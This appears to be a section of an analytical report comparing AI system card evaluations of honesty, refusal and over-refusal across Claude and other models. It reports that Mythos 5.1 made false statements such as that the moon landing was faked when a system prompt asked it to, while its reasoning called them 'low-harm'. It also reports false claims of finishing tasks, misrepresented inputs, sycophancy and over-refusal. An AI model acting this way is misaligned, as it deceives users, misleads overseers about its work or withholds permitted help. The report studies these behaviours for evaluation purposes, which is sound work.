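The factual test uses the same scoring as TruthRL, correct answers minus wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Since the score hardly changed when the model abstained less, wrong answers must have increased about as much as correct ones. This change isn't visible in the single score, but the card also gives separate rates for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

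The two measures of honesty moved in opposite directions. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims about finishing a task and misrepresented its inputs less often. On MASK, it more often followed a system prompt instructing it to make false statements, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning described these statements as false but "low-harm".

The audit comes closest to scoring several properties on the same answers. Other models carry out about 4,100 investigations of each Claude model, and most investigations include many conversations. Each investigation gets a score for sycophancy, over-refusal, cooperation with misuse and many other behaviours. Anthropic publishes the average for each behaviour, not the share of investigations without any serious failure, so readers can't tell how often the failures occur together. The audit also rates the quality of creative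 work and how consistently a model behaves when a scenario is repeated, but neither rating measures whether 16 stories differ from one another.

### Trade-offs between released models

Other cards show gains in helping with legitimate requests alongside losses in refusing malicious ones, or the reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. In a similar test, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more.

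A card may also describe a problem without including a regular test for it. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure. These cases show that the model is sometimes overconfident, but only a calibration test could show how often.

Results are hard to compare over time because the tests change. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview had separate sections on questions with false premises and on factual accuracy in several languages, but the Fable 5.1 card has neither. Anthropic also warns that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updates its evaluations. The safest comparisons are therefore between models tested together in one card.

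Low failure rates also need to be interpreted with caution. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publishing it, to clarify that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0%, which was measured on one set of prompts and cannot fall further to reflect any improvement.

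None of these differences between Claude models can be attributed to preference training, because successive models also differ in their pretraining, data and size. The refusal and honesty results for Fable 5.1 all come from the final model, with no matching results from before its preference training. Janiak and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of preference training because they tested a model both before and after it, although that model is much older and smaller.
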